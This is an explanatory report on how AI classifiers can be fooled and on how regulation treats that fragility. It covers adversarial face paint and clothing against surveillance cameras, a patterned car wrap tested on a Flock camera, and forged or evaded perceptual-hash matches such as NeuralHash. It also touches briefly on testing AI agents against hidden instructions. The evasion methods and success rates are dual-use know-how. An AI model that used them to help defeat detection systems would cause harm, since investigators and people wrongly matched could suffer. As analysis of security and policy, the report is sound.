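This guidance informs the officials who decide whether to buy or field a system, but does not bind them to a particular test result. A separate directive on autonomous weapons is stricter. Before formal development starts, a review panel must verify that plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible adversary action. A second review, before the weapon enters service, checks that the testing was adequate and requires a demonstration that the system can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That could be hard to demonstrate for adversarial fragility. In Go, attackers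 beat the repaired programs with variations on the old attack.

| Instrument | Who must act | Can a failed test stop deployment? | Attacker assumed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, if it shows that the system's security is not "appropriate" | Any unauthorised outsider | Usually the provider |
| Draft EU cybersecurity standard | Providers who choose to follow it | Not by itself | Depends on the system's circumstances | Whoever assesses compliance with the Act |
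| NIST taxonomy | Nobody | No | Describes many kinds | Nobody |
| Federal memorandum | Agencies using high-impact AI | Yes, unless an official grants a waiver | None specified | The agency, which answers to the budget office |
| Defense Department guidebook | Government test teams, as guidance | Not by itself | Worst case, whatever its cause | Officials who oversee the project |
| Autonomous weapons directive | Those developing the weapon | Yes, if the review panel is not satisfied | A possible adversary in realistic conditions | The review panel |

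### Do AI weaknesses need rules of their own?

Musser and colleagues describe a 2022 workshop organised by research centres at Georgetown and Stanford universities. Its participants thought that existing cybersecurity processes could handle many weaknesses in AI. These processes include giving each known software flaw an identifier in a public catalogue, scoring how serious it is, and telling the vendor about it. The participants saw no need to build separate processes for AI.

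Some weaknesses will fit these processes badly, because a catalogue entry is most useful if a flaw stays the same until someone patches it. If a company retrains its model every day, a weakness may disappear before anyone records it. Copies of a model that different users have adapted may not share weaknesses. Since a full repair may be impossible, organisations would spend more of their effort on limiting damage. Musser and colleagues also warn against giving this work to existing security teams without more training and resources.

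It can be unclear whether someone is attacking a system. Musser and colleagues give the example of wearing sunglasses, which makes face recognition harder but is also normal behaviour. Treating this as an attack could make it a cybersecurity problem rather than a robustness problem under Article 15, but a sensible provider would test its system on people wearing sunglasses either way.

The participants thought it was too early for comprehensive legislation on liability for these weaknesses because the law was still developing. They wanted American agencies that already regulate cybersecurity to set concrete minimum standards for AI, and governments to provide places to test models or enable independent audits. This goes somewhat further than Comiter's proposal that regulators publish guidance on suitability tests. Many participants also wanted developers of high-risk systems to disclose important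 trade-offs, such as accepting weaker security for better performance.

Existing consumer law might cover some cases. If a company advertises a model as robust when it has foreseeable weaknesses, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, could accuse it of deception. But as of 2023, the commission had not brought a case based on a vulnerable AI model.

### Could the rules defend against the wrong attacks?

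A rule is easiest to enforce if it specifies a test, and the best-developed tests use small perturbations. Musser and colleagues point out that much research on adversarial attacks assumes attackers with unrealistic abilities, such as changing individual pixels, and that more likely attacks may therefore get too little attention. If a regulator required every image network to withstand changes of up to eight brightness steps in each pixel value, developers would have to accept the drawbacks of adversarial training, and the resulting networks might still fail when someone blurred a logo.

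Defenders of risk-based rules can reply that the duty should depend on the system. Article 15's wording allows this, and the workshop recommended that organisations manage AI security through a risk-management framework. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting requirements such as robustness and cybersecurity to the level of risk. Under such a rule, the provider of a phishing detector would test it against blurred logos, and the provider of an AI agent would test it against hidden instructions.

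This reply deals with most of the wasted effort, but it makes the rule depend on someone's estimate of the attackers. The provider usually makes that estimate and also pays for any defence, so it has a reason to assume that attacks are rare. It may also sincerely believe that they are. The workshop found that organisations seldom share information about attacks on their systems, and successful evasion often leaves no trace. If the provider also assesses its own compliance, the estimate may go unquestioned until the system is in use.

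Regulators could reduce this problem without prescribing one attack for everybody. They could require a written threat model, outside review of that model when the people at risk cannot refuse exposure, and tests by attackers who know about the defence. The last requirement matters because, if a rule required only "adversarial testing", regulators could accept a good score against a fixed set of attacks as proof of compliance. Most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had scored well on tests of that kind.

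## How easily is surveillance technology fooled?

Camera surveillance that uses neural networks typically works in three stages, and an attack that succeeds at one stage may fail at the next:

1. *Detection.* A network looks for people, faces or vehicles in a picture and gives each candidate a confidence score. The system ignores candidates below a set threshold.
2. *Matching.* The system compares a face or number plate with its records, such as a list of wanted people or stolen cars.
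3. *Human review.* Someone looks at the result before acting on it, or searches the stored footage later.

Patterns on clothes and cars mostly target detection, while face paint and unusual glasses mostly target matching. To match faces, a network turns each one into a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them. The system then measures how nearly two lists, $u$ and $v$, point in the same direction:

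$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

A recognition system reports a match if the similarity between a person and a stored record is at least some threshold $t$. An attacker must lower the similarity with their own record below $t$ to evade a match, or raise the similarity with someone else's record to at least $t$ to impersonate that person.

Someone who sends a file to a content-scanning system can choose every value in the file, while someone walking past a camera can change only their own appearance, not the camera, the distance or the light.

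### Early patches, glasses and shirts

In 2019, engineers at the Belgian university KU Leuven designed a colourful printed patch that hid a person from detection software when worn around the neck, according to *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (Tangermann, 2019). *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later compared the Belgian method with others by digitally adding patches to photographs of pedestrians and testing four detectors. The Belgian method hid between 25% and 35% of the people the detectors had found without it.

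A patch on a shirt also has to work when the fabric creases, so another team measured how a shirt deformed as people moved and designed a pattern to allow for this. In physical tests, the shirt hid wearers 52% to 63% of the time, depending on the training method, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems' blind spots*.

Other early experiments used printed glasses and stickers to defeat face matching. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and describes the results as significant but sensitive to how the camera captures the image. Ordinary users would also struggle to make good enough copies.

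### Painted faces

In a study published in March 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a method that anyone could apply with face paint. A program adjusted simple geometric patterns to lower the similarity between a painted face and the same person's other photographs. The team wanted one pattern to work on every face and against networks not used to design it, so the study was partly a test of transfer attacks.

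The team tested its patterns on ten face recognition networks. It first laid the patterns over photographs, then used an image generator to produce more realistic pictures of painted faces, and finally painted the faces of 20 volunteers. The last test produced 1,120 photographs, covering five poses and two distances. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a network correctly recognised two pictures as the same person. Both columns for painted faces use the pattern that worked best overall.

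| Network | Volunteers without paint | Generated pictures of painted faces | Painted volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, first version | 99.5% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, second version | 98.6% | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 44.2% | 94.4% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| Average of all ten networks | 99.5% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

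The attack still worked about half the time against the two FaceNets, which use an older, convolutional design. It did much worse against the three vision transformers, a newer design that includes TransFace and EdgeFace. But the age of the design does not fully explain the results, because the network that resisted the paint best, at 97.2%, was IResNet18, a small convolutional one.

The simulation greatly overstated how well the attack would work and exaggerated the differences between patterns. In the generated pictures, average accuracy was 26% with the best pattern and 69% with another. When the team painted both on real faces, the figures were 80% and 83%. A simulation like this can help researchers choose which pattern to test, but it can't predict a wearer's chance of escaping recognition.

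Paint alone cannot account for the whole gap, because the two tests used different photographs. The generated pictures started from a standard collection taken in varied conditions, but the team photographed each volunteer on a single day in good, consistent light. That makes matching easier, so the paint might reduce accuracy below 80% on a street. A random pattern reduced accuracy to 94.9%, so about a quarter of the best pattern's effect could have come from wearing any paint at all.

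Several volunteers reported that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing an optimised paint pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones set a strict threshold for a match because letting in a stranger would be a serious mistake. They expect paint to work better against systems that search among a very large number of people, but did not test this.

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises in real life. They too found that digital perturbations work well in simulations but do not capture the complexity of recognising faces live.

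### The noRecognition project

In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a security specialist, presented noRecognition, a project that designs patterns for clothes and cars. Its software proposes a pattern, tests it against a detector and adjusts it if the detector still finds the person or object. Swearingen told reporters he had run about 31 million tests in a year. These were digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026).

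Swearingen also said his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he had tried. TechSpot reports that these include software used in systems associated with Flock, which sells number-plate cameras to police; Axon, which makes body cameras; and Clearview AI, which sells face recognition. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) concludes that the patterns can therefore fool those companies' devices. That conclusion is too strong, because a product may use a modified version of the software and add other checks.

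Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he could beat any single model but was still looking for a pattern that worked against many at once, so his statement does not mean that one pattern defeats all 11. Wearers would need a pattern that works against many models because they seldom know which software a camera uses.

The most detailed figures come from hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of the project's research. It lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-matching networks. One of the person detectors came from a commercial camera's software. In simulation, full-body clothing hid people from that detector in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%. *DarkCogswell* also reports that the project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, which is a good way to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the body.

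Clothing with a 61.7% success rate offers much less protection than that figure suggests, because it has to work in every view. The same is true of a sticker meant to hide a road sign from a car that remembers signs. If views were independent, the clothing would work in all of five views only about 9% of the time, though real views are not independent.

The first public test took place on 7 August at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. According to Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026), the camera filmed the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective, though the wheels had been a challenge. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) pointed out that this was a single test and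 that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

The video made the result look weaker. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three steps:

- Without a wrap, the camera was more than 90% confident that it was looking at a vehicle. Swearingen said it would save a photograph only if its confidence was at least 75%.
- With the pattern on the car's body, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect.
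- The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well, which blocked the driver's view.

The August reports do not mention covered windows. The comparison also doesn't show how much the pattern contributed. Covering the windows hides a feature that makes a car look like a car, so a plain wrap over the body and windows might have worked too. The project's black-garment test addresses this problem for clothing, but Carscoops describes no equivalent test for the car.

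If Swearingen is right that the threshold is 75%, Flock could weaken the attack by lowering the threshold. The cameras would then save more pictures of things that are not vehicles, which might be an acceptable tradeoff.

Swearingen is keeping his strongest patterns private so that camera companies cannot train their software on them. Secrecy is sensible because Go programs easily learned to resist any one fixed attack, but it also prevents independent testing. He also has a financial interest in the results. His crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing aimed to raise $5,000 and had passed $40,000 when Fast Company Middle East wrote about it. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the project's results promising but finds "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

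Other designers are working on the same idea. Koebler watched a demonstration of a shirt designed by Simon Weckert and reported on it in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (2026). Like the test at Def Con, a demonstration arranged by the designer can show that a method sometimes works, but not how often it would work against an unfamiliar camera.

### Would drivers rather hide the number plate?

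Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that a driver who wanted to avoid fines could simply obscure the number plate instead of using an adversarial perturbation. Some opponents of Flock have since chosen simple methods. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* describes a driver who obscured her plate. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that others have attacked the cameras themselves. These anecdotes fit the argument, but they don't show how many drivers prefer each method.

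The prediction does not account for drivers who want to avoid the software without breaking the law. Most American states prohibit obscuring a plate, and Motor1 quotes a driver whom Texas police stopped and told to remove a plate cover. The noRecognition wrap therefore left the Yaris's plate visible. Cluley notes that covering a car in such a pattern might also become an offence.

The journalist Benn Jordan has demonstrated a clear number-plate sticker that confuses the software but leaves the plate readable to people, according to Carscoops. This is closer to the small perturbations of laboratory research. The attacker has a reason to keep the change subtle, because a police officer may be driving behind. The sticker might still be illegal, since California bans any product that impairs the reading of a plate by an electronic device that police operate.

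Hiding the plate may not be enough. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a 2024 company presentation on Flock's "Vehicle Fingerprint", which lets police search for a car by its stickers and roof racks when they do not have the full plate. The Yaris would be unusually easy to find this way because few cars have a similar pattern. A single camera detection, or one witness who remembered the car, would give police an excellent description.

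Human review also limits what a wrap can achieve, because anyone who watches the video will still see the car. But camera networks record far more than people could watch, and OPB reports that Flock's cameras capture billions of plates a month. A pattern that reliably defeated detection could therefore protect someone from routine tracking, but probably not from investigators who already knew where and when to look.

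### Ordinary masks, darkness and bad readings

Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that covering the face would usually give "simpler and stronger anonymity" than their paint. That is a judgement, since their experiment did not include masks. They present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, not as a way for one person to avoid being identified. A mask hides information that the network uses, whereas paint leaves most of the face visible and works only if the network misidentifies it. A better network can identify a painted face correctly, but it can't recover the features under a mask, although it can learn to rely more on the eyes and forehead.

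Not every ordinary accessory helps. Across the study, networks were on average about two percentage points more accurate when volunteers wore their own glasses.

Poor light makes faces harder to match, which could help someone wearing a pattern, but it may also prevent the camera from recording the pattern clearly. Distance has a similar effect because fine details disappear, according to hamradio.my. The painted-face experiment used consistent light, so its 80% figure does not apply to a dark street.

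Infrared cameras can detect body heat, so darkness gives less protection against them. Long and colleagues, most of them at a Chinese military research institute, made a T-shirt designed to hide its wearer from both ordinary and infrared cameras. It looks plain black until heating pads reveal a pattern and change how the shirt appears in infrared. This takes up to 50 seconds. The team reports that the shirt worked more than 80% of the time in physical tests. In digital tests, its patches hid 38% to 54% of people in one set of ordinary photographs and 80% to 89% in one set of infrared images.

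The attack did better in physical tests than in digital ones, which is unusual, probably in part because the team printed only the ten patches that had done best digitally. The team had also trained the detectors further on data it chose, so the results may not carry over to commercial cameras. It counted a person as hidden when the detector's confidence fell below 50%, and an operator who chose a lower threshold would miss fewer people.

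Number-plate readers make many mistakes without any attacker. Jalopnik reports that the Californian town of Roseville found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. It does not explain how the town counted, and the figure may not be typical. But even a reader this poor could track a car that passed enough cameras. If each of ten cameras independently had a 29% chance of reading the plate, the chance that at least one did so would be

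$$1-0.71^{10}\approx 97\% .$$

A driver who wants to avoid being tracked therefore needs a method that works almost every time, even against cameras that usually fail.

### Is it safe to rely on these methods?

People who use an evasion method usually can't tell whether it has worked. A protester who walks past a camera in a patterned shirt isn't told if the software recognises them, and may find out only when the police arrive.

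Researchers from Microsoft, Harvard, Swarthmore College and Citizen Lab, which studies digital surveillance, raised this danger in 2020. They found that most proposed attacks were not ready for real-world use, according to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020). Advocates had already approached them about using such attacks where failure could lead to imprisonment.

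Testing on people is still limited. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe their study as one of the most extensive physical tests of its kind, but it had only 20 volunteers. The paint defeated recognition about three times in four in simulation, but only about one time in five on real faces, and less than one time in ten when the vision transformers were tested on those faces.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier worries that adversarial clothing is mostly "security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without protecting them. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he argues that nobody has reason to trust such products without serious testing. Even if a product passes a test, a new version of the recognition software could undo its effect without the seller or wearer knowing.

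This second point gives the camera's operator a lasting advantage. An operator can update the software on every camera at once, while people who own a patterned shirt have to replace it. An operator may also keep old footage and run new software on it, so a pattern that works today may not protect the wearer from a search next year.

Schneier's doubts matter most for people who depend on the clothing working. Someone who would merely prefer that shops not track them loses little if it fails, and some wearers value it mainly as a visible protest.

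### Making the system see someone else

Evasion mostly affects the search for the person who attempts it, while impersonation can lead the police to someone who had nothing to do with the attack. With faces, impersonation is also harder than evasion, because the attacker has to bring the list of numbers that represents their face close to one particular record. To evade a match, they can move it away from their own record in almost any direction.

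Borsukiewicz and colleagues review experiments on impersonating another person. One method designs make-up that causes a network to mistake one person for another, but it needs photographs of both people and a new computation for each attacker. Another uses 3D-printed shapes worn on the face, which can also get past checks meant to detect fake faces. A third projects light onto the face and needs special equipment and controlled lighting. The noRecognition project lists impersonation among its aims, according to hamradio.my, which gives no success rate.

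Evasion can also accidentally harm someone else. Some face searches return the closest records, however poor the match. If a disguise pushes the right person down the list, an innocent person may come first, and a careless investigator could treat that result as an identification.

False records may be easier to create with number plates. To protest against plate readers, the designer Kate Rose made clothes printed with what look like plates, including one that spells out part of the US Constitution, as Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes. If just one camera recorded a printed plate that belonged to a real car, even once, the database would place that car somewhere it had never been.

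Deliberate false matches have caused serious losses in at least one case, the Chinese tax fraud that Raff and colleagues describe. But the system fooled in that case verified the identity of people who came to it and did not search for suspects in public.

Two accounts of wrongful police stops involving Flock cameras mention no attacker, so the stops look more like ordinary errors than attacks. Jalopnik reports that the journalist Joel Feder was detained after a camera wrongly flagged the car he was driving as stolen, and Cluley writes that police have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after incorrect plate matches.

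A deliberate false match could be hard to recognise because accidental ones are so common. Jalopnik cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock cameras had flagged as stolen were false alarms. Officers could catch many errors of either kind by comparing the car and its plate with the alert before stopping the driver.

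## On what grounds has surveillance been restricted so far?

Since 2019, lawmakers, courts and companies have restricted several kinds of surveillance, usually for reasons unrelated to attackers. Adversarial fragility has been a prominent argument mainly in the dispute over software that would search people's phones for images of child sexual abuse.

The more common reasons for restricting surveillance are easy to confuse with adversarial fragility because some also concern mistakes. Suppose police use live facial recognition to compare the faces of people at a march with a watchlist. If the system identifies everyone correctly, it threatens their privacy, and fear of being identified may deter others from protesting. If it makes more mistakes with Black marchers than with white ones, the problem is bias. If it mistakes a marcher for a wanted burglar because of poor light, that is an ordinary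 error. If no law limits whom the police may put on the watchlist, they may lack legal authority. Adversarial fragility matters only if someone tries to make the system fail, for example by wearing a pattern that hides their face from it.

### American bans on facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The ordinance containing the ban, the Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), begins with seven findings. One is that facial recognition's danger to civil rights and liberties substantially outweighs its claimed benefits, and that the technology would worsen racial injustice and expose people to continuous government monitoring. Others concern the past use of surveillance to intimidate minorities and the need for enforceable safeguards, but none of the seven mentions accuracy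 or attackers.

An ordinary error prompted San Francisco's review. In 2014 a number-plate reader mistook Denise Green's Lexus for a stolen car, and six officers forced Green to kneel at gunpoint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). The city paid $500,000 to settle the resulting lawsuits. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported the ban, objected that face recognition misidentified women and people of colour more often, but argued that even if this were fixed, the technology could still be used to track people in real time.

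The same ordinance requires city departments to get approval for other surveillance technology, including number-plate readers. A department has to report on the likely effects on civil rights, the cost, and any known failures elsewhere, and explain how it will protect the information it collects from unauthorised access. This last requirement concerns theft of the data, not attempts to fool the camera. A department could list adversarial attacks among the known failures, but the report does not have to include a test of them.

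By August 2020, 13 cities and towns in California, Massachusetts and Maine had banned government use of face recognition, according to *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020). Selinger and Hartzog wanted a national ban on police use, for all five of the common reasons. They thought a perfectly accurate system might be even more dangerous, because the authorities would want to use it more. They mention that face masks had raised some algorithms' error rates to between 5% and 50%, but people were wearing those masks because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

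In June 2020, the U.S. Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society with nearly 100,000 members, called for governments and companies to suspend face recognition wherever it could foreseeably harm people's rights, until adequate laws were in place. Its *Statement on Principles and Prerequisites* (2020) relies on bias, unreliable results, damage to rights and the lack of regulation. Computer scientists might have been expected to raise adversarial examples too, but "security" appears only once, in a list of risks to consider, and could refer to stolen data as easily as to adversarial attacks. The committee was writing specifically about bias, so its members may still have thought attacks important, but they could call for a suspension without relying on them.

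Later American measures have followed the same pattern. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match and held him for almost 30 hours. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit by agreeing that its officers would not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result. This rule responds to ordinary error and bias, though it would also give some protection to someone an attacker had impersonated. In May 2025 senators from both parties, concerned mainly about privacy, introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which would limit face recognition at airport checkpoints.

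### Rulings in Britain and Strasbourg

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case after the force's cameras scanned crowds he was in. The court found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had assessed the privacy risks inadequately and had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. But Bridges lost on proportionality, the legal test of whether a measure is suitable and necessary for its aim and whether its benefits justify its effect on rights. The judges accepted that the possible benefits outweighed the small effect on him.

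In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police apparently used face recognition to identify him from pictures posted online, then to find him in the metro, where they arrested him. The system seems to have worked as intended, and a network that was easier to fool might have protected him. The court called the technology highly intrusive and warned that using it against peaceful protesters could discourage others.

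The Metropolitan Police in London won a more recent case. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of a privacy group, challenged the force's policy on live facial recognition. In its judgment of 21 April (*Press Summary*, 2026), the High Court of Justice rejected the argument that the policy gave officers unlawfully broad discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras, as Local Government Lawyer reports. An ordinary error had given Thompson a reason to sue, but the legal dispute was about discretion. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

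Courts generally decide the points that the parties argue. The judges decided these cases on questions of discretion, privacy and protest, so we can infer little about how they would have weighed evidence that the cameras were easy to fool.

### The AI Act and Britain's planned law

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country has to authorise these uses in its own law, and a court or an independent authority must normally approve each one in advance.

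The Act's preamble justifies the ban mainly by the effect on private life, the feeling of constant surveillance and the risk that people will avoid demonstrations. It adds that technical inaccuracies can lead to discrimination, and that police have little chance to check a live result before acting on it. The last concern applies equally to a match engineered by an attacker, but the preamble mentions only inaccuracy. Article 15 will separately require permitted systems to resist attack. The EU has therefore treated fragility as a defect to control in the systems it allows, and has banned other uses for different reasons.

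Britain is planning its first law specifically on police use of face recognition. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November after a public consultation, the law will set out powers and duties and create an independent oversight body. It will be introduced through the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

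The government states its reasons in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It wants clearer law in place of a "patchwork", proportionate use based on intelligence, and independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. If a force breaks the rules, the new watchdog could seek a court order to stop it using the technology. The announcement does not mention people who try to fool the cameras. It reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, but the number of arrests does not show how many wanted people walked past undetected. The watchdog will advise on standards and emerging risks, so it could still ask for tests against disguises.

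### How software recognises a banned picture

Concern about attackers has played a much larger part in the dispute over client-side scanning, which means checking content on a user's own device before it is encrypted or sent. End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from searching users' messages on its own computers, but software on the user's device could search them instead.

The software usually looks for known images by perceptual hashing, which turns a picture into a short fingerprint. An ordinary cryptographic hash also produces a short code, but changing a single pixel changes the code completely. A perceptual hash is meant to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. One simple version has three steps:

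1. Shrink the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels.
2. Describe its brightness as a sum of smooth waves, and keep the 64 broadest ones, which capture the overall layout.
3. Write 1 for each wave whose strength is above the median and 0 for each of the others. The result is a fingerprint of 64 bits.

Write $f(x)$ for the fingerprint of a picture $x$, and $H$ for the number of bits in which two fingerprints differ. The software reports a match with a banned picture $b$ if

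$$H\big(f(x),f(b)\big)\le T,$$

where $T$ is a threshold. To make the banned picture escape, an attacker looks for a small perturbation $d$ that moves its fingerprint more than $T$ bits away, so that $H(f(b+d),f(b))>T$. To make a harmless picture $z$ match, the attacker looks for one that brings its fingerprint close to the banned one, so that $H(f(z+d),f(b))\le T$. The second task is usually harder, as impersonation is with faces.

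Raising $T$ makes escape harder but causes more false matches. If the fingerprints of unrelated pictures were random, the chance that one of them would match a given entry on the banned list would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\binom{64}{k}.$$

Suppose the list has a million entries and people send a billion harmless pictures a day. The software would wrongly flag about 37 pictures a day with $T=4$ and about 10 million with $T=10$. These estimates are for random fingerprints, but many real photographs have similar layouts, so the actual numbers could be higher.

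Some perceptual hashes, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA, use fixed formulas like this one. Companies have used PhotoDNA on their own servers for years. Other perceptual hashes use neural networks and can be attacked with the same gradient methods as an image classifier.

### Apple's plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs before uploading them to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each picture into a 96-bit fingerprint, and the system would compare it with fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them. An employee would then look at low-quality copies of the matching pictures before the company reported anyone. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

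That estimate was for ordinary errors, but Apple had also considered forged matches. Its published design included a second perceptual hash, kept secret on its servers, to reject harmless pictures that someone had altered to fool the first. The design did much less to prevent evasion. It required the fingerprints to be identical, so changing one of the 96 bits was enough to avoid a match. An offender could also turn off iCloud Photos, because the phone checked only pictures being uploaded to it.

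The iPhone's operating system already contained a version of NeuralHash. Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer had extracted it and published instructions for running it, and another researcher soon produced two unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that the second hash would catch such cases. Because the software has to run on users' phones, an attacker can obtain it and prepare a white-box attack, which is much harder when matching happens on a company's servers.

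Apple postponed the plan on 3 September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The scientists who wrote to the EU in July 2023 said Apple withdrew it less than two weeks after the launch, partly because people had "already" manipulated the system. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* calls this account of Apple's motives speculation. The two-week figure also doesn't fit the dates well, since Apple took four weeks just to postpone the plan.

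The timing alone does not show why Apple changed its mind, because privacy groups were protesting during the same weeks. In a 2023 letter to a campaign group, Apple wrote that scanning everyone's stored pictures would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to searches for other kinds of content. It also mentioned parents whom other companies' systems had flagged over ordinary pictures of their babies. The forged matches may have added to the pressure, but Apple's explanation does not depend on them.

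### Published attacks on perceptual hashes

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested whether people could alter pictures to evade detection by several perceptual hashes. Their black-box attack succeeded on more than 99.9% of pictures while preserving their content. The changes varied, so adding a few altered copies to the banned list would not stop the attack. They estimated that a threshold high enough to make the attack difficult would probably make the system flag more than a billion pictures a day.

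Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) attacked NeuralHash in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. They used gradients to alter pictures so that they either escaped detection or matched another picture's fingerprint. Standard edits sometimes changed the fingerprint too, so an offender might not need any expertise. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) showed in *Squint Hard Enough* that an attacker could also forge matches for PhotoDNA and for PDQ, a hash developed by Facebook. Neither of these uses a neural network, so the weakness is not confined to neural networks.

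These experiments tested only the hash, not a complete reporting system. To frame a user under Apple's design, an attacker would have had to get about 30 forged matches into that user's library, and the forgeries would also have had to fool the secret second hash. A human reviewer would then have seen harmless pictures, unless the attacker had chosen ones that looked illegal, such as pornography with young-looking adults. An attacker who only wanted to evade detection would have faced none of these obstacles. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that offenders could evade detection than that attackers could frame users.

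### Scientists and child-protection groups

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, often called "Chat Control", that would let authorities order companies to search private messages, including encrypted ones, for abuse material. Hundreds of researchers opposed it in the *Joint statement of scientists and researchers* (2023). EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, summarised the statement's three main reasons in its *Open letter* (2023), and the first is that detection is flawed and vulnerable to attack. CDT's *Letter from Public Interest Technologists* (2023) warned that client-side scanning could fail, be evaded and be abused, and linked to published studies of attacks.

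A further letter followed in September 2024, from 304 researchers in 33 countries, which Reuter, in *Wissenschaft schlägt wegen neuem Chatkontrolle-Vorschlag Alarm*, prints in full. Its first objection is again that offenders can easily alter banned pictures to escape and that anyone can alter an innocent picture to match. The researchers add that settings which reduced both kinds of error would make the fingerprints reveal more about the original pictures, perhaps enough to reconstruct them. Their other four objections would apply even if nobody could fool the software:

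- Scanning a message before encryption defeats the purpose of encrypting it.
- The search covers everybody, including people whom nobody suspects.
- Governments could add other material to the banned list, such as political criticism, and the public could not tell because the list contains only fingerprints.
- The extra software on each phone could have flaws that let criminals or hostile states search it.

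The last objection is about security, but the concern is that someone could break into the phone, not that they could fool the hash. More than 500 scientists signed another letter in September 2025, according to *'Danger to Democracy'*, a page by Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. They described all known algorithms for detecting new abuse images as fundamentally open to evasion.

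The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that searches the web for abuse images, answered the 2023 letter point by point. On forged matches, the charity replied that people can also pull fire alarms to waste firefighters' time, and that society punishes them instead of closing fire departments. It added that forging a match without access to the banned list takes far more effort. The fire alarm analogy fits attacks meant to flood the police with reports better than attacks on an individual, because a false fire alarm doesn't accuse anyone of a serious crime.

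The charity replied that it detects and removes tens of thousands of images a day with perceptual hashing, and adapts when offenders try to evade detection. It also objected that the scientists never specified an acceptable error rate, and that the many false matches critics had predicted for PhotoDNA never occurred. This is good evidence that hashing finds many images when offenders do not alter them. It can't show how many altered images escape, and most of it comes from matching on servers, where offenders cannot examine the software. Still, the reply refutes any argument that the technology is useless because a determined offender can evade it.

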